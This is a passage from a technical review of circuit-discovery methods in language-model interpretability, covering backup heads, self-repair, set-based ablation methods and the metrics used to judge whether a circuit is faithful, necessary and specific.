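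They tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks, including IOI and factual recall. For each feature, they compared two predictions of the ablation's effect, one from a linear classifier and one from the model's gradient, the same quantity that attribution patching uses. Among single-feature ablations that had some effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the classifier in 17–35%. The classifier did poorly partly because it read only the final token, so it predicted zero effect for features active only at earlier tokens, and predictions of zero counted as wrong.

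In an example Guo and colleagues chose for illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

The gradient closely predicted the effect of small changes to a feature, and it remained useful for changes as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. The tests changed features one at a time or compared whole sets by their total effect, so they do not show that gradients can find backups.

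### What to report

Each score needs an interval that accounts for the sampling of both sets and prompts. A researcher can obtain one by repeatedly resampling the orders and prompts and recomputing the scores. With 144 intervals at the 95% level, about seven will miss the true value on average, so a claim about all the scores together needs wider intervals. It also helps to report the number of evaluations, any truncation threshold and whether the method corrected its proxy.

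If the conclusion depends on a ranking, the researcher should repeat the whole estimate with new sets and prompts and report how much the top of the list changes. If each value has a standard error of 0.006, two heads whose values differ by 0.01 will appear in the right order about 87% of the time. A rank correlation over all 144 heads can hide changes at the top of the list, or exaggerate them if most heads have values near zero. The share of repeats in which each head makes the top ten is more informative.

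The third item is how well the scores predict v on sets not used in the fitting. Correct estimates can still fit poorly. In the three-component game, the exact Shapley values explain 64% of the variation across all eight sets, while the best formula with one term per component explains 73%. The remaining variation comes from interactions, and an auditor should know how large it is. A good fit on random halves of the components may not extend to a nearly intact model, so the test sets should include some with only a few components missing, as well as the exact joint removal that the finding is about.

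## Finding backups and scoring components as sets

Comparing the effect of ablating a set of components together with the sum of their individual effects can reveal redundancy, but it does not show which components can replace one another, or whether a component outside the set could replace them. To find out, researchers either ablate the known components and search the rest for any that become important, or score whole sets from the start.

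### Preemption and overdetermination

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to the definition of a cause that ablation relies on. Under this definition, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause does and would not have happened otherwise. Ablating one component tests for this dependence, but the test fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

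In the standard example from the study of causation, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw even though her throw caused it. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can. If both rocks hit at the same instant, this is overdetermination, in which several causes act together and each would have been enough alone.

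In the three-component game, P and B could be related as a component and its spare or as a component and its counterweight, since v is the same in both cases. We can distinguish the cases only by looking at the outputs of P and B in the intact model. Mueller treats the IOI backups and the Hydra effect as preemption, which fits a spare that comes into use but not a counterweight, which is active all along.

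Mueller also points out that one event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. A hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Self-repair has the same structure. Removing the name movers triggers the backups' response, and the answer then depends on that response, but the answer is much the same as if nothing had been removed.

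A component can therefore influence a member of the circuit without visibly affecting the final output. In Pythia-70M, a previously identified circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the output measure, and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. Researchers can look for what drives a backup in the same way, by measuring the backup's output.

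### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits at the level of connections. A receiver is a component that takes input from one or more senders, and the senders combine in one of three ways. In an AND gate the receiver needs all of them, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate their contributions add. The table is for two senders.

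| Gate | Ablation direction that finds both connections | Connections that keep the gate working | Connections to cut to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising | Both | Either one |
| OR | Denoising | Either one | Both |
| ADDER | Noising or denoising | Both | Both |

The last two columns show why a search for the smallest sufficient circuit tends to omit backups. One connection from each OR gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so a second only makes the circuit larger. For its removal to stop the behaviour, a circuit must include every connection in the OR gates but only one from each AND gate.

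The connection that survives from an OR gate may also be arbitrary. Suppose a search tests connections one at a time by noising and discards any whose removal changes nothing. It discards the first OR connection it tests and keeps the other because no alternative is left, so the order of testing determines which one survives. When Chen and colleagues repeated their searches with 30 random seeds, circuits found by noising alone varied more than circuits found by noising and denoising together. ACDC tests connections one at a time in this way. Among its IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, two found by noising alone differed by about 22 more connections on average than two found by noising and denoising together.

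Chen and colleagues searched for connections once by noising and once by denoising, and kept the same number from each search. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same receiver in GPT-2 small. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. They measured damage by KL divergence, which grows faster than the change in logits, so the ADDER result doesn't establish that the contributions add exactly.

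In the IOI circuit, the senders to an OR gate nearly always belonged to the same class of heads, while the senders to an AND gate usually came from different classes. This fits the idea that OR gates join interchangeable routes. The counts of each gate type are less informative because they depend on the search method. ACDC found similar numbers of AND, OR and ADDER gates, while a method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDER connections. Some ADDER connections also get the wrong label if the circuit found in one direction is larger than the circuit found in the other.

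An OR label identifies possible substitutes, but not which one works in the intact model or which responds to a particular failure.

### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation starts from a particular failure. The researcher supplies a primary set K, such as the three name movers, and asks which other components matter more once K is gone. Gong and colleagues score each candidate u in four steps:

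1. Ablate u in the intact model and record d(u), the change in the logit of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Ablate K and record the new logits.
3. Ablate u as well and record d(u | K), the further change.
4. Compute score(u) = size of d(u | K) − size of d(u).

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and such a change has size zero. A component that is equally important before and after K's removal scores zero, however important it is.

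The proof that intact-model scores can miss a backup uses a model with two candidates, b and n. Let q be 1 when K is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and let b and n both have activation 1. The logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

where w is a fixed set of logit changes that favours the answer. While q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, which does not appear in the formula. Any score based on a candidate's own activation, gradient and removal effect must therefore treat b and n alike. Once q = 0, ablating b removes w, while ablating n still has no effect.

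The theorem shows that such a pair can exist, but it doesn't show that real backups are this well hidden. It also covers only information about one candidate at a time. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output strength followed that of the name movers in the intact model, and a known backup ranked above another head 93% of the time.

The change in u's effect, d(u | K) − d(u), equals the sum of all interactions that involve u and at least one member of K. With three primaries, this sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. A researcher can get this total without measuring each term.

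However, the terms can cancel. In the three-component game, B's removal effect rises from 0 to 1 if K contains only P. If K contains both U and P, B's removal effect stays at 0, because nothing can produce the behaviour without U. The +1 interaction between P and B and the −1 triple term sum to zero. K should therefore contain components that do the same job and leave out upstream components that their backups also need.

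#### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They judged each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup from the eight documented ones ranks above a randomly chosen head outside that group.

| Ranking by | State of the model when scored | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of single removal effect | Intact | 0.603 |
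| Best of the standard attribution methods tested, a variant of attribution patching | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of removal effect | Name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Change in the same attribution-patching variant | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since a gradient method does almost as well when researchers take the same difference. Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and only six of the top 20 are.

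The backups are worth finding because removing them along with the name movers costs 1.30 logits, compared with 0.28 for the name movers alone.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues tested whether any similar damage would make the same heads important. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth, lost logit difference and overall change to the output. With these sets as K, the ROC-AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

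Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers, so a method that removes the same heads has an advantage when scored against those labels. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the answer, and three of them are documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

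The main limit is that the analyst must supply the set K. An incomplete set can be enough, since the score was 0.94 with one name mover and 0.97 with two. Extra heads do more harm than missing ones. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Evidence from other parts of the circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four classes of heads, using three prompt forms for each, and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. The correlation between this contribution and the conditional score was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. The evidence supports using the score to list candidate backups more than using it to estimate how much each one repairs.

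### Pinning the components that would respond

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) deals with preemption by preventing the backup from responding. In the rock example, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw makes a difference again. Researchers who study actual causation, or what caused a particular event, call a fact held fixed in this way a witness.

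In a transformer, a witness is a component downstream of the ablated set M. The researcher pins it, which means holding its output at the value from the intact run. The effect of M with witnesses W is

effect(M; W) = intact output − output with M ablated and W pinned.

Pinning reversed which of two groups of heads had the larger ablation effect on the IOI task. Without pinning, the loss was 0.74 logits from ablating the backups and 0.14 from ablating the name movers. With pinning, it was 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers. The 0.14 is what the model loses if someone deletes the name movers, while the 1.16 is closer to what those heads contribute before anything compensates. An auditor who plans to delete the name movers needs the 0.14 figure.

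Pinning does not solve overdetermination. If both rocks hit the bottle together, Suzy's throw still has no effect when we hold fixed that Billy's rock hits. Likewise, if two heads are always active and each is sufficient for the behaviour, a researcher has to ablate them together. Pinning can also hide a real effect. If a researcher ablates an S-inhibition head and pins every name mover, the head can no longer act through them.

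The right witnesses are usually unknown, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average the effect over many choices of M and W, and call the result a witness-integrated set effect. Sampling sets reveals redundancy when M contains both a component and its substitute. If the substitute is outside M, pinning reveals the redundancy.

To see what sampling sets can add, suppose we ablate every possible pair of components in the three-component game with the idle component D. Each component's score is the average loss for pairs that contain it minus the average for pairs that do not.

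| Component | Average loss with it in the pair | Average loss without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| P | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| D | 1/3 | 1 | −2/3 |

Single ablations give P, B and D the same score, but ablating pairs ranks P and B above D. Only the order of these scores is meaningful. D scores below zero because including it takes a place that a more important component could have filled.

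### JuntaLearner

Sampling enough sets for every component is too slow in a large model. JuntaLearner, the algorithm in *Slaying the Hydra*, instead learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every candidate an inclusion score of 0.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest candidates as the set M. Repeat this to get several sets.
3. For each set, choose a fixed share of the candidates downstream of it at random and pin them. The share can be zero.
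4. Ablate each set, using outputs from a text with a different answer, and measure the loss in logit difference.
5. Adjust the inclusion scores so that sets causing larger losses become more likely. Selection is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so this step uses the gradient of a smooth approximation.
6. Repeat, and reduce k when the leading candidates stop changing or the steps for that size run out.

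The set size k falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, and from 142 to 7 in five stages for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several components are missing, and small sets then help to separate the important components from those that happened to be selected with them.

For the final ranking, JuntaLearner adds up each candidate's gradients over the whole run, after putting the steps on a common scale and capping unusually large values. It does not use the inclusion scores because the training procedure rescales each score's updates, so a large effect on a few steps and a small effect on every step can lead to the same final score.

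Training with shrinking sets gave better circuits than training on single components in all three models that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested. Pinning every eligible component, however, gave worse circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task, but ablating them reduced task performance less. The default settings for all three models pin nothing. The evidence for JuntaLearner therefore mainly supports ablating sets, even though witnesses are the motivation for the method.

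Its running time depends on the number of training steps, not the number of candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact single ablations. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than exact single ablations.

### Matryoshka Attribution

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) also learns a ranking from sets, but it aims to preserve the behaviour when only the first k components are kept, for every k. Each circuit therefore contains all the smaller ones.

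Each component i has a learned score sᵢ, which starts at 0. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a circuit size k at random, from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. Find the constant c for which the values αᵢ = 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ + c)) sum to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by αᵢ × its normal output + (1 − αᵢ) × its output on a text with a different answer.
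4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

Suppose four components have scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2. For k = 2, the constant is 0 and the values are about 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.12. For k = 1, they are about 0.62, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.03. The order is the same at both sizes, and each component is closer to intact when k is larger. Because k changes at every step, one run trains the whole ordering. Methods that learn a separate selection for each size used about 50 times as much compute in Arora and colleagues' comparison.

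The method is closely related to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, one step of plain gradient descent from equal scores gives the integrated-gradients scores, shifted to average zero. Further training can go beyond integrated gradients because each new gradient comes from a model in which some components are already more intact than others. The partial mixtures make training smooth, but a finished circuit keeps or replaces each output completely, so researchers still have to test it that way.

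### What each method assumes and optimises

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it measures or optimises | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate labelling | Text pairs, a search method and equal circuit sizes | Which connections matter under noising and under denoising | About two searches |
| Conditional co-ablation | A primary set | Growth in a component's effect after that set is removed | Two ablations per candidate, or 283 evaluations for 141 heads |
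| JuntaLearner | Text pairs, set sizes and the share to pin | Damage from ablating the set | A fixed number of training steps |
| Matryoshka Attribution | Text pairs and a loss | Behaviour that remains when everything outside the set is ablated | A fixed number of training steps |

The last two methods optimise different things, so they can rank the same components differently. A component may be enough to produce a behaviour when its partners are present, but other components may easily replace it when it is removed. In the tests by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, JuntaLearner usually found circuits whose removal did more damage, while Matryoshka Attribution was often better at finding circuits that preserved the behaviour.

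Neither objective requires a ranking to reveal every backup. In the game with D, keeping U and P preserves the behaviour, so the order U, P, D, B is as good as U, P, B, D for circuits of every size. For removal, ablating U is enough, so the other three can follow in any order. The training process may still place B above D, as in the calculation with pairs, but a component with a low rank could be a backup.

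A researcher can combine these methods. A learned ranking can suggest the main components, and direct effects or attention patterns can separate those that write the answer from those upstream. The researcher can then use the answer-writing components as K and run conditional co-ablation on the rest. If backups appear, the researcher can add them to K and repeat the search to check whether they have backups of their own, reusing the effects already measured in the intact model.

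### Do the documented backups really take over?

The recovery of the IOI backups seems to conflict with the findings of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured how much removing each backup changed the logit difference, first with the three name movers intact and then with all three ablated. The third column shows the interaction between each backup and the name movers as a group.

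| Head | Removal effect, name movers intact | Change once they are ablated | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | +0.113 | −0.015 | Like a name mover |
| 10.6 | +0.177 | +0.097 | Like a name mover |
| 10.1 | +0.110 | +0.017 | Like a name mover |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | +0.009 | Like a name mover |
| 10.2 | +0.052 | +0.260 | Attends equally to both names |
| 11.9 | +0.045 | +0.066 | Attends equally to both names |
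| 9.7 | +0.336 | +0.028 | Attends mainly to the repeated name |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.596 | Attends mainly to the repeated name |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers hardly gain importance. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for about four-fifths of the total gain. Head 11.2 harms the task in the intact model and helps only after the name movers are removed, so it is not a dormant backup.

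Separating the rank of the heads from the size of their gains resolves part of the conflict. ROC-AUC depends only on order, and most heads in GPT-2 small show no gain when the name movers are removed, so even a small gain can put a head above most of the others. The ROC-AUC of 0.941 is compatible with a few large gains and several small ones, and the conditional ranking leaves two of the eight backups outside its top 20.

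The studies also measure different effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measure only changes in the difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's, whereas Gong and colleagues measure changes across the whole vocabulary. If ablating a head lowers both names' logits by 0.3, that difference stays the same, but other words become more probable, so conditional co-ablation still measures an effect. This probably matters because Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of each backup's squared effect lay along the difference between the two names.

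Conditional co-ablation also ignores the direction of an effect. Head 11.2 goes from harming the logit difference by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Its removal effect rises by 0.60 but becomes smaller in size, so a size-based score computed on the logit difference alone would fall, even though this head has the largest gain in the table.

The two studies also used different replacement values. Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zero, which also removes the part of a head's output that is the same on every sentence. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues used outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps that part. The conditional ranking held up under mean and resampled replacements, so zero ablation alone probably does not explain the disagreement. But those replacements came from ordinary IOI sentences, in which one name occurs twice, so they do not reproduce the three-name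 ablation.

Finally, Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads on the documented list using a third measure, each head's direct effect after the name movers were ablated. A head's direct effect can grow without its removal effect growing if later components offset the additional contribution.

A researcher could find out which difference matters most by scoring the eight heads on one set of prompts with both replacement methods and both output measures. Until then, the safest way to describe a backup is to state which heads were removed, how they were ablated and which measure was used. For example, replacing the three name movers' outputs with outputs from sentences with unrelated names raises head 10.2's importance for choosing between the two names by 0.26 logits.

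## Testing whether a circuit is enough, needed, specific and stable

Every ranking method produces a proposed circuit, and the same tests apply whichever method found it. Separate tests must show whether a circuit C is enough for a behaviour, needed for it, specific to it, or the only route to it, because a circuit can pass one test and fail another.

| Claim | Score | Evidence for the claim | How it can mislead |
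|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | Faithfulness: F(C) = [v(C) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)] | Close to 1 | Another circuit may do as well |
| Needed | Removal score: R(C) = [v(N) − v(N∖C)] / [v(N) − v(∅)] | Close to 1 or above | C may contain parts that every task needs |
| Specific | Specificity score: the smaller of 1 and R(C), minus the average damage to other tasks | Close to 1 | The other tasks may be too few or too different |
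| Only route | The largest gap between v(C∖K) and v(N∖K), over all sets K inside C | Close to 0 | The search may miss the K that matters |

### Enough but not needed

The IOI study reported faithfulness as v(C) divided by v(N). The formula in the table comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), and it subtracts v(∅), the score with every candidate ablated, from both v(C) and v(N) before dividing. Suppose v(N) is 4, v(C) is 2.5 and v(∅) is 1. The IOI study's ratio is 0.625. Ablating every candidate lowers the score by 3, and C preserves 1.5 of that, so F is 0.5. The formula becomes unstable when v(N) is close to v(∅), because it then divides by a number near zero.

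The removal score has the same denominator. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues introduced it in *Slaying the Hydra* under the name "kill". The two scores are related by

F(C) = 1 − R(N∖C).

Testing whether C is enough is therefore the same as testing whether everything outside C is unnecessary. It does not test whether C itself is necessary. Subtracting one score from the other gives

F(C) − R(C) = (interaction between C and the rest) / [v(N) − v(∅)],

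where the interaction is the joint removal effect minus the sum of the two separate ones. A circuit can thus be enough without being needed if the rest of the model is redundant with it. If C and the rest work only together, C can be needed without being enough. The three-component game contains both cases.

| Candidates | Circuit | F | R | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, P, B | {U, P} | 1 | 1 | Both routes need U |
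| P, B (U always intact) | {P} | 1 | 0 | B takes over when P is gone |
| U, P, B | {U} | 0 | 1 | U has no effect without P or B |

The second row describes a common design, in which the researcher tests only the components that write the answer and leaves everything upstream intact.

The published IOI circuit is closer to the third row. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured a loss of 3.68 logits from ablating all 144 heads, 4.75 from ablating the 26 circuit heads, and 1.44 from ablating the other 118. The circuit's removal score is 4.75/3.68, or 1.29, and its faithfulness is 1 − 1.44/3.68, or 0.61. That faithfulness is well below the 87% in the original study, which used a different replacement method and the plain ratio. The removal score is above 1 because the other heads push towards the wrong name.

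### Damage to other tasks

A circuit can have a high removal score simply because it contains parts that the model uses for everything. The specificity score of Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, which they call "net", therefore subtracts the damage that removing the same circuit does elsewhere:

specificity = min{1, R(C)} − average over other tasks j of max{0, Rⱼ(C)}.

The cap at 1 means a circuit gets no extra credit if removing it does more damage than ablating every candidate. The floor at 0 prevents an improvement on one task from offsetting damage to another. In Qwen3-1.7B, circuits ranked by signed EAP-IG scores matched the best methods on removal in four of five tasks, but their specificity was negative in three. The same heads repeatedly ranked near the top for different tasks.

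In their May 2026 study, Li and Subramani measured a specificity gap, which is how much accuracy on a task drops when they remove its own circuit, minus the average drop when they remove other tasks' circuits. The specificity score instead compares how removing one circuit affects different tasks.

A single task's gap can suggest that a circuit is specific when the average gap over all tasks does not. A task's gap is the drop in its score from removing its own circuit minus the drop from removing the other circuit. Suppose removing circuit A lowers the score by 50 points on both task A and task B, and removing circuit B lowers it by 10 points on both. Neither circuit is specific, but the gap is +40 for task A and −40 for task B. The average is correctly zero, but a positive gap on one task may mean only that removing one circuit does more damage than removing the other.

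Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each prompt's own circuit Cᵢ the task circuit covers:

coverage = average over prompts of |C ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

| Units | Scoring method | Median coverage | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
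| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks did pass a test of necessity. For this, Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set that had the same number of heads and the same number of blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

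This averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks. An auditor who stopped there would have found a consistent circuit that mattered far more than expected by chance, but would have missed that ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage.

Discarding the components that two circuits share may not isolate the task-specific part. Li and Subramani tried this with the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. For every task except addition, removing the components found only in that task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For addition, removing them cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

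The circuits also depended too much on the scoring method. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

Specificity results depend on which tasks are compared. A circuit for copying names could look specific when compared with addition and science questions, even if it also copies place names and dates. The comparison should include tasks that share the target task's format or some of its steps. Accuracy on each task also needs room to fall. The intact models scored between 57% and 88% on true-or-false logic, where guessing would give about 50%, so that task is poor at detecting damage.

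### Searching for remaining routes

In the original IOI study, Wang and colleagues proposed testing completeness by removing the same set K from the circuit C alone and from the whole model N, then comparing v(C∖K) with v(N∖K). If nothing outside C can replace a missing part, the two values should stay close for every K. This test is slightly weaker than the earlier definition of "only route", because it allows C to contain its own backups.

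In the three-component game, {U, P} scores 1 on both faithfulness and removal. But when K = {P} is removed from both the circuit and the whole model, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 1, because B compensates for the loss of P. The gap shows that the circuit omits the route through B. Faithfulness and removal are special cases of this test. Faithfulness compares v(C) with v(N), where K is empty, and removal compares v(∅) with v(N∖C), where K is the whole circuit.

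The IOI circuit has too many possible sets K to test them all. A researcher can first test groups of components that do the same job, then random sets, and then sets built greedily by adding whichever component widens the gap most. If a gap appears, conditional co-ablation can identify the components responsible. If no gap appears, the search supports the claim only for the sets and replacement methods it tried.

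Researchers can test every subset of a dozen components. Yavuz (2026) did so in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, following a demonstration by Goodfire. In that demonstration, Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step riddle about the film *The Lion King*, whose first step leads to "Simba". Removing 18 neurons changed the model's answer to "Simba".

Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced the activations of each of their 4,096 subsets with those from the first-step question. Replacing all 12 activations made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing those of random neurons never did. The smallest subset that changed the preference had one to eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons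 in common each changed the preference.

These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 4, any five neurons reverse it, so two non-overlapping groups of five can each reverse it. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven, and any two groups of seven overlap. Consistent with this, non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data and describes the pattern as exploratory.

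### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers long tested new methods on their own tasks with their own versions of faithfulness, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) standardises both. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, a simple multiple-choice task and the ARC science questions in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It excludes models from tasks they do badly on, which leaves twelve combinations of model and task, with addition and subtraction counted separately, as are the easy and hard ARC questions. A second track tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

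Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement values. Researchers find circuits on training prompts, tune their methods on validation prompts and can check them on a public test set. The leaderboard uses a private test set, whose IOI sentences contain names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

The benchmark compares methods at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections. Two summaries combine the sizes:

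CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = the area under f(k), where higher is better.

CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = the area between f(k) and 1, where lower is better.

CPR is suited to finding components that help with a task, while CMD is suited to explaining what the model does, including the role of components that work against the right answer.

In Mueller and colleagues' tests, random circuits had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. EAP-IG did best on average. On IOI, it scored 0.03 in GPT-2 and 0.02 in Qwen-2.5, while exact patching of one connection at a time scored 0.02 and 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly in Qwen because they had to use fewer prompts for it, and because the effects of single connections may not predict their joint effects. A method that considered many connections at once was not the best either, so it is unclear from the benchmark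 how much interactions matter.

#### Faithfulness above 1

A circuit can outperform the model it comes from. On IOI, a circuit that keeps the name movers but leaves out the negative name movers may have a larger logit difference than the intact model, which gives it a faithfulness above 1. This excess raises CPR, and high faithfulness at one circuit size can offset low faithfulness at another.

The leaderboard shows how large this effect can be. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR very close to 1. Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka Attribution ranked first with an average CPR of 5.6, while the next method averaged 1.95. Matryoshka Attribution's circuits must therefore greatly exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared its released circuits with JuntaLearner's by summing 1 − CMD over the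 twelve public test sets, where a perfect total would be 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for this reason, and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than 20% of the connections account for 80% of the range of circuit sizes, while those with less than 1% account for under 1%. Even a random ordering gains about 0.25 in CPR between the last two sizes, because the final circuit is the whole model.

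The circuit recognition score (CRS), from Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, averages over size on a logarithmic scale instead:

CRS = sum of wⱼ × min{1, h(ℓⱼ)}, divided by the sum of wⱼ.

Here ℓⱼ is a circuit size, h is the score at that size, and wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a log scale. Doubling a circuit from 1% to 2% of the connections therefore counts as much as doubling from 10% to 20%.

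In a made-up example, two methods are tested at the benchmark's ten circuit sizes. The first has a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size below the whole model. The second has a faithfulness of 0 for circuits with up to 2% of the connections and 1.1 for circuits with 5% to 50%. Both have a faithfulness of 1 for the whole model.

| Method | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good from the smallest circuits | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
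| Good only from 5% | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The second method scores better on both CPR and CMD, even though it does not work at all for small circuits. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found the same reversal between two real curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. Because CRS is capped, a circuit with a faithfulness of 5 counts as perfect, so it is best to report CMD as well.

### How much did ignoring interactions cost?

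*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compared methods on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B (fifteen model–task pairs). The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated word list, and tracking which object is in which box. The candidate components were attention heads. The researchers computed the removal and specificity scores for circuits of up to about 25 heads and used CRS to summarise all three tests.

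| Ranking method | Removal, mean (worst) | Faithfulness, mean (worst) | Specificity, mean (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 (0.38) | 0.61 (0.38) | 0.54 (0.28) |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 (0.38) | 0.59 (0.32) | 0.48 (0.21) |
| Exact single removals, signed | 0.64 (0.37) | 0.59 (0.31) | 0.47 (0.12) |
| Exact single removals, by size | 0.56 (0.29) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.40 (0.13) |
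| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 (0.24) | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.36 (−0.03) |

The default version of JuntaLearner, which learns from removing sets of heads, scores only 0.01 higher than exact single removals on two tests and the same on the third. The researchers chose each model's default by its median score on the same five tasks, which gives it a small advantage. The tuned version has a larger advantage because they chose its settings separately for each task and each score.

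Ignoring interactions when choosing a group of heads to keep or remove lowered the scores very little on average. Keeping the sign of each head's individual effect mattered much more. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects lowered the scores by 0.07 to 0.09, probably because this puts heads that oppose the right answer near the top. Removing those heads along with the helpful ones cancels some of the damage.

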